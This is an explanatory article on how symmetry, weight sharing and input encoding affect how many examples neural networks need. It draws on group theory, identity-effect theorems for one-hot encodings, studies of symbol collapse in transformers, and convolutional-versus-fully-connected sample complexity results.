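# How neural networks find symmetries from little data, and how input representation affects the number of examples they need

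## What are symmetry, inductive bias and sample efficiency?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the correct answers for a set of examples. Two networks can need very different numbers of examples for the same task, and symmetry is one reason. A picture of a cat still shows a cat when turned on its side, and a network whose structure reflects that fact needs no extra examples for the turned picture. Researchers study these effects using group theory, the branch of algebra that describes reversible transformations, and learning theory, the study of how many examples a task requires.

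For example, children who practise adding numbers of two or three digits can then add much longer ones. The Common Core Standards Writing Team's *Progressions for the Common Core State Standards in Mathematics (draft)* (2015), a companion to US school standards, explains why. Place value reduces any long sum to a series of single-digit sums, and ten units of one place always make one unit of the next. Teachers only need to use enough digits to show the whole method.

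Many networks do not make this step. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, asks why they fail to extend addition from 16 digits to 32 when a child who has learned the rule can apply it at any length. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It got 92% of those sums right, but only 0.08% when each number had an extra zero in front (049+007 instead of 49+07), and 0.02% on true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds column. Yet the training data contained all 200 single-column steps, meaning every pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. The network had one layer and a width of 16, so the results illustrate a kind of failure but do not show what larger transformers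 can do.

Other networks do generalize from short sums to much longer ones. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), LSTM and Mamba, two designs that read their input one item at a time, trained on sums of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, provided they could use an external tool. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), several training runs on sums of at most three digits produced models that add 5,000-digit numbers, though other training schedules fell short. Short examples can therefore be enough, but we still need to explain why this is true only for some networks.

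### Groups, orbits and what one example settles

A square image can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Doing any two of these rotations in succession gives one of the four; for example, 90 and then 180 degrees makes 270. The 0-degree rotation changes nothing, and each rotation can be undone by one of the four. A *group* is a set of transformations with these properties, where (ab)c also always equals a(bc). Mathematicians call this group C4, and its size, written |C4|, is 4. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses C4 as its running example.

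Write g·x for the image x after the turn g. The *orbit* of x is everything that the group can make of it:

Orb(x) = {g·x : g in G}

An ordinary photograph has an orbit of four pictures. A blank square has an orbit of one.

A function f is *invariant* if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and every x. Naming the animal in a photograph is an invariant task, since rotating the photograph doesn't change the animal's name. A function is *equivariant* if f(g·x) = g·f(x). Tracing the animal's outline is an equivariant task, since rotating the photograph rotates the outline in the same way. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group leaves the outputs unchanged.

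These definitions lead to what can be called the orbit argument. If f is equivariant and a learner has the correct value f(x) for a single input x, it can work out f(y) for any other y in the orbit of x. Some g in the group satisfies y = g·x, so f(y) = f(g·x) = g·f(x), and the learner has both g and f(x). If f is invariant, f(y) = f(x), so one labelled photograph determines the label of four.

The symmetry and the example at x place no constraint on the label of an input z outside the orbit of x. Given an invariant function f, we can change its value to any other label on the whole orbit of z, and the new function is still invariant and still agrees with f at x.

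A two-by-two grid can be coloured in black and white in 16 ways. Under quarter-turns, these grids fall into six orbits: all white, one black cell, two adjacent black cells, two diagonal black cells, three black cells and all black. If each grid has a yes-or-no label, a learner with no assumptions must see the labels of all 16, because 2^16 = 65,536 labellings are possible. A learner that assumes turning a grid never changes its label has only 2^6 = 64 labellings to choose from, and needs six examples, one from each orbit. The assumption reduces the number of examples by a factor of 16/6, or about 2.7. The factor is less than four, the number of rotations, because some grids look the same after a turn. Such grids become rarer as the grid size grows, so the factor approaches four. It is 512/140, or about 3.7, for three-by-three grids and 3.98 for four-by-four grids.

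### The networks and their training

In a *fully connected* layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, passed through a simple nonlinear function. Each connection has its own weight. Several such layers in a row make a multilayer perceptron.

A *convolutional* layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image or sequence. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) lists the layer as invariant to translation. In the stricter terms above, it is equivariant, because shifting the input shifts the output. The network becomes invariant once a later step sums or averages over positions.

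A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one step at a time, applies the same weights at every step and carries a memory forward. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, describe this as weight sharing over time and use it to teach a very small network to add.

A *transformer* uses attention, in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from the others, with weights computed from the content. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) proves that attention layers are a kind of graph network, which operates on items and the links between them, regardless of the items' order. A transformer therefore needs a separate signal for position to distinguish 12 from 21.

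*Gradient descent* is the usual way to set a network's weights. It measures the error on the training examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, moves each weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. Common variants include stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, and Adam, which also rescales the step for each weight separately.

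Neural networks take numbers as input, so symbols must be encoded as numbers. *One-hot encoding* gives each symbol a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For example, among the ten digits, 3 becomes (0,0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0). Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so the encoding does not represent the fact that 3 is nearer to 4 than to 9. The choice of encoding affects what a network can do with symbols that were not in its training data.

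### Task, architecture and learning procedure

The word "symmetry" can refer to three different things in this field, and confusing them leads to wrong predictions.

A symmetry of a task is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same, whatever network is used. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after any number of quarter-turns. Handwritten digits do not fully have this symmetry, because a 6 becomes a 9 after a half-turn.

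A symmetry of the *architecture* holds whatever the network's weights are. For example, averaging a perceptron's outputs over all four rotated copies of an image makes the result invariant before training begins, so each orbit counts as one example.

Whether constraining a network helps depends on the task. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested this with points on a ring whose labels alternate around the circle, so that a turn by one n-th of the circle changes no label. One network averaged over the n correct turns. Another averaged over n turns with steps 0.7 times as large. With n = 4, the second network averages a point at 0 degrees with points at 63, 126 and 189 degrees, two of which have the opposite label. It needed more examples than a network with no averaging, and its disadvantage grew with n. Adly calls the study exploratory, but he reports this result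 with the most confidence, and it is evidence against the idea that any constraint of the right size will save data.

A symmetry of the *learning procedure* is subtler. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, call a learning algorithm A equivariant if

A({g(x_i), y_i})(g(x)) = A({x_i, y_i})(x)

In words: transform every training input and the test input in the same way, keep the labels, and the prediction comes out the same. (If the algorithm involves chance, the predictions have the same probabilities.)

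Their linear example shows why. Let the columns of X be the training inputs, y the labels and w the weights. A step of gradient descent replaces w by w − ηX(Xᵀw − y), where η sets the step size. If a second run uses data rotated by a matrix U, which turns X into UX, and starts from the rotated weights Uw, its errors are the same, because (UX)ᵀ(Uw) = XᵀUᵀUw = Xᵀw. Its new weights are therefore Uw − ηUX(Xᵀw − y), which is U times the first run's new weights. The two runs stay rotated copies of each other at every step, and their predictions agree. Random starting weights from a Gaussian distribution are equally likely to point in any direction, so the second run does not need a deliberately rotated start. Li and colleagues extend the reasoning to the first layer of any fully connected network. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so its symmetry is smaller, but it still covers every reordering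 of the input coordinates.

A quarter-turn of an image is such a reordering of its pixels. A fully connected network trained and tested on upright cats will therefore do as well as one trained and tested on sideways cats. But a network trained only on upright cats may still fail on sideways ones, because the training procedure can have a symmetry that the trained network lacks. The procedure's symmetry can even be a handicap. If the pixels of all images were scrambled in one fixed way, a fully connected network would do no worse, which means it doesn't benefit from the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. A convolutional network does benefit from this, and loses that benefit when the pixels are scrambled.

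### Inductive bias and the counting of examples

Many rules fit any finite set of examples. The 10,000 sums in Shintani's training set fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that adds numbers up to 99 correctly and answers 0 for anything larger. Dawes and colleagues compare this to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who asked how anyone can tell that a person is following the rule of addition and not another rule that gives the same answer on every sum so far.

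An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these rules to another when the data fit both. Battaglia and colleagues write that it can come from several sources, such as the architecture, a penalty on large weights or, in Bayesian models, the prior probabilities. They add that a strong bias reduces the data needed but makes the learner less flexible, and that a bias that does not match the task makes results worse, as Adly's ring shows. In the grid example, the bias was the restriction from 65,536 labellings to 64. If the true labelling had been among those excluded, the learner could not have found it with any amount of data.

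*Sample complexity* is the smallest number of training examples, n, that a learning method needs to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen reliability. In Li and colleagues' definition, the learned function must err on at most a fraction ε of new cases, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the n examples and any randomness in training. This must hold for every data distribution in the class under study. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least nine in ten training sets must produce a network that gets at least 95% of new cases right. Experimenters use rougher versions. Adly took the smallest training set with which three of five runs reached 80% accuracy, which corresponds loosely to ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.4.

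*Sample efficiency* is the comparative notion: of two learners on the same task, the more efficient one reaches the same accuracy from fewer examples.

Theory gives a first estimate of how many examples symmetry can save. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) studies a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples, and shows that building in invariance to a finite group multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the group. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that group size sets the maximum saving, while other properties of the transformations determine how soon a learner gets close to it. For all reorderings of d items, the maximum saving is enormous, a factor of d! (d factorial), but learners approach it slowly. Adly rightly warns that these proofs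 cover kernel methods and do not automatically carry over to ordinary networks trained by gradient descent.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

The definition of sample complexity assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Wei stresses that longer inputs break this assumption. If all training sums have at most 16 digits, a 100-digit sum has probability zero under the training distribution, so a guarantee about average error on that distribution doesn't cover it. Answering such inputs correctly is called *out-of-distribution generalisation*. When the inputs are longer than any in training, it is also called *length generalisation*.

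The usual test on a random held-out fifth of the data measures neither. Shintani checked this with a baseline that only looks up each column's step in the training sums. It answered every sum correctly in a random fifth of the two-digit data, but scored zero when the test set contained the sums with sustained carrying and the training set had none.

The pattern of a model's errors on a task like addition is better evidence of whether it has learned the rule than whether its accuracy reaches 100%. A small, steady chance of error per column suggests that the model knows the rule but sometimes makes mistakes applying it. A fall in accuracy from 92% to 0.08% because of one added zero suggests that the model's method depended on the layout. Wei takes a stricter view, on which even one wrong answer shows that a model lacks the rule. That seems too strong, since people who know how to add also make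 mistakes, and more often on long sums.

Dawes and colleagues use the phrase *radical generalisation* for extrapolation far beyond the training distribution that requires more than surface correlations. They argue that it is possible if and only if the function is equivariant under some known symmetry. The "if" follows from the orbit argument, provided that the examples touch every orbit that matters. Addition has such a symmetry, since f(n + k, m) = f(n, m) + k for every whole number k. The group is infinite, so a finite set of sums can determine infinitely many others. They limit the "only if" to learners that assume nothing except symmetry. A learner that assumes the answer is a polynomial of degree four can extend five points to the whole number line without using a group. Their argument also assumes that the learner already has the symmetry, whereas a network that begins with random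 weights must either get it from its architecture or find it in the examples.

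## Why do plain networks fail on symbols they have never seen?

If people are told that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones, most will say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z occurred in the examples. Linguists call such a rule, which accepts a form only if two of its parts are the same, an *identity effect*. English has one in "salad salad", which means a lettuce salad rather than a fruit salad.

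Many neural networks do not extend rules about whether symbols are identical to symbols they have never seen, and some provably cannot. Tupper and Shahriari (2016) gave the first version of the proof in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) extended it to the usual training methods in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*.

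### The theorem on invariant learners

Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to the input w after training on the data set D. Let τ be a transformation of inputs, and let τ(D) be the data set with τ applied to every input and the ratings left alone. The theorem has two conditions:

1. τ(D) = D. The transformation leaves the data unchanged.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). The learning procedure has τ as a symmetry, in the sense of the previous section.

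It follows that the learner rates w and τ(w) alike, and the proof is one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

The first equality uses condition 1 and the second uses condition 2.

Now let τ swap Y and Z in the second position of a word and leave all other words unchanged. It turns YY into YZ. The training words contain no Y or Z, so τ(D) = D. Any learner that satisfies condition 2 for this τ must therefore give YY and YZ the same rating, and at least one rating is wrong.

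This τ is not a symmetry of the task. Renaming letters in both places at once, which turns YY into ZZ, preserves the identity rule, but renaming them in the second place alone turns a good word into a bad one. So the theorem is about learners with too much symmetry, whose training procedure treats two words as interchangeable even though only one of them follows the rule.

Training usually involves randomness, so the theorem applies across many runs rather than to each one. Tupper and Shahriari show that YY and YZ receive the same average rating, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that the two ratings have the same probability distribution. A single network may still rate YY above YZ, but only by chance.

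### Why gradient descent on one-hot letters meets the condition

With one-hot encoding, each letter takes 26 entries and a two-letter word takes 52. Y is the 25th letter, so YY has 1s in entries 25 and 51, and YZ has 1s in entries 25 and 52. The first layer of a fully connected network has one column of weights for each entry, c1 to c52. It computes c25 + c51 for YY and c25 + c52 for YZ, and the rest of the network receives only that sum.

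Before training, the columns c51 and c52 are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution. The gradient for a column is an error signal multiplied by the input entry that feeds the column. Entries 51 and 52 are zero in every training word, so training leaves both columns unchanged, or shrinks them by the same factor if there is a penalty on large weights. The two columns also don't affect how the other weights develop, because they contribute nothing to the output on a training word. After training, the ratings of YY and YZ differ only because the sum includes c51 for YY and c52 for YZ, and these are interchangeable random vectors.

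Extra layers do not help, since only the first layer touches the input. Nor does Adam, because this τ only swaps two input entries.

Weights that solve the task exist, but training does not find them. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) gives such weights for a network with one hidden layer. The network adds up the absolute differences between the two input vectors and accepts the pair if the total is below a threshold. On one-hot letters the total is 0 for YY and 2 for YZ. Gradient descent does not move c51 towards those weights if entry 51 is never active during training.

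### Three encodings of the same rule

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested the prediction on 24 matching words, AA to XX, and 48 mismatched words drawn at random from the 552 without Y or Z. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 5,000 passes through the data. They repeated the experiment 40 times, drawing new mismatched words each time. They encoded each letter as a vector of 26 numbers in one of three ways: one-hot, random vectors at right angles to one another, or a code with three randomly chosen entries set to 1 and the rest to 0.

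All the networks except some of the one-layer ones learned the training words almost perfectly. With one-hot or random orthogonal vectors, their ratings of the new words showed no pattern. With the three-bit code, they rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, but their ratings were far from perfect.

Each step of gradient descent changes the first layer's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. The trained layer's response to a new letter is therefore its random initial response plus a learned part that depends only on the dot products between the new letter's vector and the training letters' vectors. If the vector for Y is orthogonal to the vectors for A through X, the learned part is zero. This explains the failure with both one-hot and random orthogonal vectors. Unused entries explain only the one-hot failure, because every entry of a random orthogonal vector is active.

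The partial success with three-bit codes probably comes from overlap between the codes. A given entry is inactive in one letter's code with probability 23/26, and in all 24 training letters' codes only about 5% of the time, so nearly every entry that Y uses has been active in training. The network can learn from AA that an entry active in both places counts in a word's favour. YY has three such entries, while YZ has none about two-thirds of the time.

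Overlap alone is not enough, though. Tupper and Shahriari had also tried random bit codes, without the limit of three active bits, and their networks gave YY and YZ the same high rating. Those networks also had a different nonlinearity and a different optimiser, which ran for at most 100 iterations, so we can't tell from the two experiments which change mattered.

Even with a good code, the network can't recognize repetition in every input. Twenty-four training letters in a space of 26 or more dimensions always leave at least two directions free. If two vectors α and β have equal length and are at right angles to each other and to every training letter, the theorem applies to them whatever the code, so the learner must give (α, α) and (α, β) the same rating. These vectors are not letters, and it is fair to object that no one would present them, but they show that the network's success on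 YY comes entirely from what Y's code has in common with the codes of A to X.

In a second experiment, Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and passed its ten output probabilities to another, which learned from pairs of the digits 0 to 7 whether both were the same digit. The second network did better on pairs with 8 and 9 when the recogniser had trained for one pass through the data than for twelve, even though twelve passes gave the best recognition. A good recogniser puts nearly all its probability on one digit, so its output is almost one-hot and the codes for different digits barely overlap. A poor recogniser spreads some probability over other digits, so its outputs for 8 and 9 overlap with those for the digits used in training.

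### Equality from random vectors

Geiger and colleagues agree that one-hot inputs prevent generalisation, and they extend the point to encodings with one yes-or-no entry per property. A network trained on red squares and blue circles may handle a blue square, but if its training data had contained no circles, the weights for "circle" would still be random. They disagree with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who concluded from such failures that networks need built-in symbolic operations to learn rules of this kind.

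Their own networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and took pairs of vectors as input, each made up of ten random numbers. Each training pair appeared only once, and the test used vectors that were absent from training. Accuracy rose above chance almost at once and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. It rose faster when the vectors had first been adjusted in a separate task, such as sorting the same objects by three, five or ten yes-or-no properties. These results come from the best settings found in a wide search, so they show what such networks can do rather than their typical performance.

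None of this contradicts the theorem, because condition 1 no longer holds in any useful way. Ten-dimensional vectors have only ten independent directions, and a thousand random pairs cover them all, so the only linear transformation that leaves every training pair unchanged is the identity. The simplest result from Brugiapaglia and colleagues requires training to find a unique best set of weights, which they admit is unlikely in practice, but their later results need only an ordinary run of stochastic gradient descent or Adam. They kept the assumption that the data leave some directions untouched, which Geiger and colleagues drop.

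A network's output changes continuously with its input, so a network that has learned to accept the pair (x, x) also accepts (x, x′) for every x′ close enough to x. Geiger and colleagues prove that no choice of weights avoids this. This causes few problems when the symbols are far apart.

They also trained a recurrent network on sequences of the form ABA, a pattern from studies of infants, without any counterexamples. An ordinary output layer chooses among the training symbols, so it could never produce a new one. Instead, they had the network predict a vector and took the symbol with the nearest vector as its answer. The network succeeded, but only after tens of thousands of training examples.

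A task on pairs of pairs was harder still. The right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. The researchers then took a network that had learned simple equality and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It was above chance with no training on the new task and nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. However, they had arranged the three copies by hand, so the network did not have to discover the task's structure.

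### How few symbols are enough?

A thousand examples is a lot for a rule that people learn from eight words. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, traced the number to how much the network's internal features change during training. These features change a great deal in *rich* training, but in *lazy* training they stay close to their random starting point, and the network mostly learns how to weight them. Scaling the network's output and adjusting the learning rate to match moves it from one regime to the other.

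The researchers drew L symbols as random vectors of d numbers, trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs of them, and tested it on new random vectors. For rich training with three or more symbols they derived an approximate test accuracy of

1/2 + 1/2 · Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives about 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, and d does not appear in it. In lazy training, the number of symbols that guarantees a low error grows with d². Simulations agreed with both results.

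The rich network succeeds because of the weights it learns. Some hidden units weight the two symbols identically and contribute to the answer "same". Others weight them with opposite signs and contribute to "different". When the symbols are equal, their contributions cancel within each unit of the second kind, so only the units for "same" affect the answer. When the symbols differ, nothing cancels, and the network answers "different" because training has given the units for that answer larger output weights.

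A network trained on five symbols, each a random vector in 64 dimensions, can sometimes give the right answer for a new symbol because its vector partly overlaps the old ones. On average, 5/64, or about 8%, of its squared length lies in the directions that the five training vectors span. Training does not change the weights in the other 59 directions, but only the sign of the output counts, so this small overlap can be enough if the learned weights are large compared with the random initial ones. One-hot vectors for different letters do not overlap at all, so the theorem holds for them however rich the training.

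Tong and Pehlevan found the same advantage for rich training on images of bit patterns and geometric shapes. On photographs, where "same" meant two pictures from the same category, the network with the richest training did worst, and they suspect it overfit.

### Networks that treat both letters alike

A fully connected network has separate weights for the two places, so Y in first place and Y in second place are unrelated inputs. Tupper and Shahriari mention weight sharing as one remedy. A recurrent network shares weights by multiplying both letters by the same matrix. Suppose that matrix turns Y and Z into the untrained random vectors c and c′. The rest of the network could then tell YY from YZ, because it receives (c, c) for YY and (c, c′) for YZ.

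Brugiapaglia and colleagues nevertheless state a version of their theorem for recurrent networks, but its proof has a gap. The last step replaces the second c in (c, c) with c′, on the grounds that c and c′ have the same distribution. But the pairs (c, c) and (c, c′) have different distributions, because the two vectors are always equal in the first pair and almost never equal in the second. A network of the form they consider could rate a word higher the closer its two vectors are, so it would rate YY above YZ whenever c and c′ differ.

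Their experimental evidence is still discouraging. They trained LSTMs (a common recurrent design) with one to three layers of 32 units, and none generalised with one-hot or random orthogonal letters. With the three-bit code, the LSTMs generalised less clearly than the fully connected networks, and adding layers made them worse. Shared weights make the right answer possible but do not ensure that training finds it. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) studies the related problem of copying binary digits, where a standard network has no preference for treating all positions alike.

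Transformers also use the same vector for a symbol wherever it occurs, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues left open whether they can learn identity effects. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied this question in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) by training a model on one alphabet and testing it on another. They proved, in a simplified setting, that transformers can learn to label new symbols correctly if the training symbols are diverse enough, but that producing a new symbol as the answer is much harder.

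Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, work out when labelling succeeds. Their learner judges a word by its similarity to the training words, and this similarity doesn't change when the letters of both words are renamed in the same way. They assume, roughly, that a matching word such as CC and a mismatched one such as CD differ in their similarity to words that share no letters with either. A very wide fully connected network with one-hot letters violates that assumption in the lazy regime, because its similarity depends only on the lengths of the input vectors and the angle between them, which are the same for AA and CC as for AA and CD.

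When the assumption holds, errors come from chance repetitions of letters among the words, which bias the learner towards particular letters. With 24 letters, two random matching words share a letter about 4% of the time, and two random mismatched words about 16% of the time. Larger alphabets make these repetitions rarer. Guan and Bradic show that the arrangement of the repetitions matters as well as their number, so learners trained on two sets with equally diverse symbols can generalise differently.

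Producing new symbols is a separate difficulty. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained ten-layer transformers on small logic problems ("If A then B. A. Is B true?") and tested them with symbols that never occurred in training. Standard transformers failed. One cause was that the vectors of the unused symbols had *collapsed*, meaning that they had become nearly the same vector. Let W_i and W_j be the output weights of two symbols that are never a correct answer. Lazić and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between them by at most

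1 − λη + ηr²p

where η is the step size, λ the strength of the penalty on large weights, r a bound on the size of the features that feed the output layer, and p the highest probability that the model gives to either symbol on a training example. Once the model fits its data, p is close to zero and the distance shrinks at every step. In the two-letter problem the vectors for Y and Z at least stayed different. Here they merge, and a problem with several new symbols becomes unreadable.

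The effects of the remedies are consistent with this diagnosis. Adding an attention layer that copies symbols straight from the input was enough when a single symbol was new and the training alphabet had 9,600 symbols, but it failed at every alphabet size when all the symbols were new. Freezing the symbol vectors at their random starting values let the models generalise, and so did resetting them every 100 steps, provided that the alphabet was large or the model had the copying layer. Lazić and colleagues note that general-purpose models usually benefit from trainable vectors, so freezing is not a satisfactory fix for such models.

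Large pretrained models show signs of the same problem. Google's Gemma 3 models reserve 99 tokens that do not occur in training. The average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors is 0.78 in the smallest model, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and 0.24 in the largest, compared with 0.01. Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model further on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were reserved tokens. A pretrained model has an advantage with a new variable name only if the name consists of tokens whose vectors pretraining has made distinct.

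## How many examples does weight sharing save?

With weight sharing, an example of a digit in one place also trains the network to recognize that digit elsewhere. The saving varies with the task, and in the studies below it ranges from nothing to a factor that grows with the square of the input's length.

### A convolution as a constrained fully connected layer

Suppose a layer has four inputs, x1 to x4, and three outputs. If it is fully connected, every output uses every input, so there are twelve weights. A convolution with a window of two inputs computes

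y_j = ρ(a·x_j + b·x_(j+1)) for j = 1, 2, 3

where ρ is the nonlinear function. This is a fully connected layer whose three rows of weights are (a, b, 0, 0), (0, a, b, 0) and (0, 0, a, b). Six of the twelve weights are zero, and the other six take only two values. *Sample complexity bounds for categorical Markov random fields via Discrete Diffusions* (2026) uses this layer as an example of weight sharing, with two free numbers that the layer uses six times in all.

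The zeros and the repeated values are separate constraints. The zeros make the layer *local*, meaning that each output depends only on a small window of the input. The repeated values are the weight sharing. A layer that keeps the zeros but has six independent weights is *locally connected*, and researchers use such layers to separate the effect of locality from that of weight sharing.

With weight sharing, the gradient for a is the sum of the gradients that its three copies would have as separate weights, so each training example provides evidence about a from three positions.

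Having fewer weights does not seem to fully explain the benefit of weight sharing. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The convolutional networks were more accurate than the fully-connected ones whatever the number of weights.

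In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a highly constrained convolutional network on digits from US postal codes, scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. It had a 1% error rate when allowed to reject about 9% of the digits. Earlier experiments by LeCun (1989) on simple digit images had shown that a network's architecture strongly influences how well it generalises.

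### Copying a digit to a new place

In 1998 Gary Marcus devised a task in which a learner copies five-digit binary numbers. The training numbers are all even, so they end in 0, and the test numbers are odd. Marcus reported that people usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty.

In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers gave the task to two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, each with five inputs, five outputs and no hidden units. They trained both on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the 16 odd numbers from 1 to 31, counting an answer as correct only if all five digits were right. Both networks learned the even numbers perfectly. On the odd numbers, the fully connected network averaged 12% correct over 100 random starts, and the convolutional network averaged 100%.

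The fully connected network fails for the same reason as the networks that had never seen Y and Z. Its output i is

W_i1·x1 + W_i2·x2 + W_i3·x3 + W_i4·x4 + W_i5·x5

Each weight's gradient is proportional to its input, and the last input, x5, is 0 in every even number, so the five weights attached to x5 keep their random starting values.

Suppose training has taught the network to copy the first four digits exactly and to output 0 for the fifth. For an odd number, the first four outputs are then x_i + W_i5, and the fifth is W_55. Mitchell and Bowers read any output above 0.5 as a 1, so the fifth digit is right only if W_55 happened to start above 0.5. The whole number is right only if the other four random weights are also too small to flip the remaining digits. Some runs will meet both conditions for some odd numbers, which is why the average is above zero.

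A convolution with a window of three computes output i as u·x_(i−1) + w·x_i + v·x_(i+1). The first four positions are enough to move w to 1 and u and v to 0. The fifth position uses the same three weights, so it copies its digit correctly even though it never received a 1 in training.

Mitchell and Bowers note that the task is easy for people only because the digits in the input and output visibly correspond. If each position had its own arbitrary symbols and the output were shuffled, "!h*7@" might map to "8j?:y", and guessing the output for an unseen symbol would be much harder. A fully connected network faces a similar problem from the start, because nothing in its structure marks the fifth input and the fifth output as the same position.

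### Sharing across words

Weight sharing can also express a symmetry unrelated to position. Mitchell and Bowers trained networks to sort three-word sequences into two patterns: ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and ABB, as in "ga ti ti". Each of the twelve words in the vocabulary was a one-hot vector. The four test sequences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", used only words that did not appear in the 32 training sequences.

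As with the identity rule, renaming words the same way in every position is a symmetry of the task, so "ga li li" is ABB just as "ga ti ti" is. The 12 × 11 = 132 possible ABA sequences form a single orbit under renaming, as do the 132 ABB sequences. By the orbit argument, an invariant learner could learn the task from one example of each pattern.

Mitchell and Bowers shared the weights across words, whereas a convolution over time would still have separate weights for every word. They wrote each sequence as a table with a row for each word and a column for each of the three positions. In "wo fe wo", the row for "wo" is 101, the row for "fe" is 010, and all the other rows are 000. In "wo fe fe", the rows for "wo" and "fe" are 100 and 011. The network applies the same two filters to every row and keeps each filter's largest value.

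Filters with weights (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) solve the task. Their largest outputs are 2 and 1 on an ABA sequence and 1 and 2 on an ABB sequence, whichever words appear. A network that learned such filters from "ga" and "ti" would handle "wo" and "fe" equally well.

The trained network classified all the test sequences correctly. An otherwise identical network with a fully connected first layer scored 45%, about chance. Mitchell and Bowers restarted any run that did not reach 100% on the training data, so both scores come from networks that had fully learned the examples. They also worked out the symmetry themselves and arranged the input to suit it. The experiment therefore shows that shared weights can let a network apply a rule to new words once someone has identified the symmetry.

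### A gap that grows with the square of the input

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network by setting some weights to zero and others equal, so a proof that the fully connected network needs more examples must take the training algorithm into account. Li and colleagues do this using the symmetry of gradient descent described earlier. If every training and test input is rotated in the same way, the predictions stay the same.

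They begin with a simple case in which each input has d entries, one of them +1 or −1 and the rest 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero entry. A learner with this rotational symmetry can base its prediction only on the dot products between the new input and the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of new inputs have their nonzero entry in a position where every training input has a 0. For these inputs, all the dot products are zero whichever sign the entry has, so the learner gets half of them wrong on average, and its overall error rate is at least a quarter. A convolutional network can add up the entries, so it needs only one example to learn which sign goes with which label.

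Their main task has 2d inputs, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. The label is the sign of

(x_1² + … + x_d²) − (x_(d+1)² + … + x_(2d)²)

so it depends on which half of the input has the larger sum of squares. A two-layer convolutional network can square each entry, add up the squares in each half, and multiply the two sums by separate weights. If the first layer is already in place, only those two weights and a constant remain to be learned, and the number of examples needed does not depend on d.

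A fully connected network trained by gradient descent needs on the order of d² examples. A Gaussian cloud of points looks the same after any rotation, so a learner whose training procedure has rotational symmetry must do equally well on every rotated version of the rule. With two inputs, rotating by 45 degrees turns x_1² − x_2² into 2·x_1·x_2. With 2d inputs, the rotated versions include every rule of the form "the sign of u·Rv", where u and v are the two halves of the input and R is any rotation in d dimensions.

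Such a rotation has d(d − 1)/2 free numbers, which is 499,500 when d is 1,000. Li and colleagues prove that at least (C/ε)^(d(d−1)/2) of these rules, for some constant C, differ from one another on at least a fraction ε of inputs. Each label provides at most one bit, so n labels can distinguish at most 2^n rules. The learner therefore needs a number of examples proportional to d².

The proof covers fully connected networks of any depth and width, and training with momentum, a penalty on squared weights or any schedule of step sizes. It does not cover Adam, whose symmetries include reorderings of the inputs but not all rotations. For Adam, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result with a different task. Each image is a ring of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the learner must tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or separated by one black pixel.

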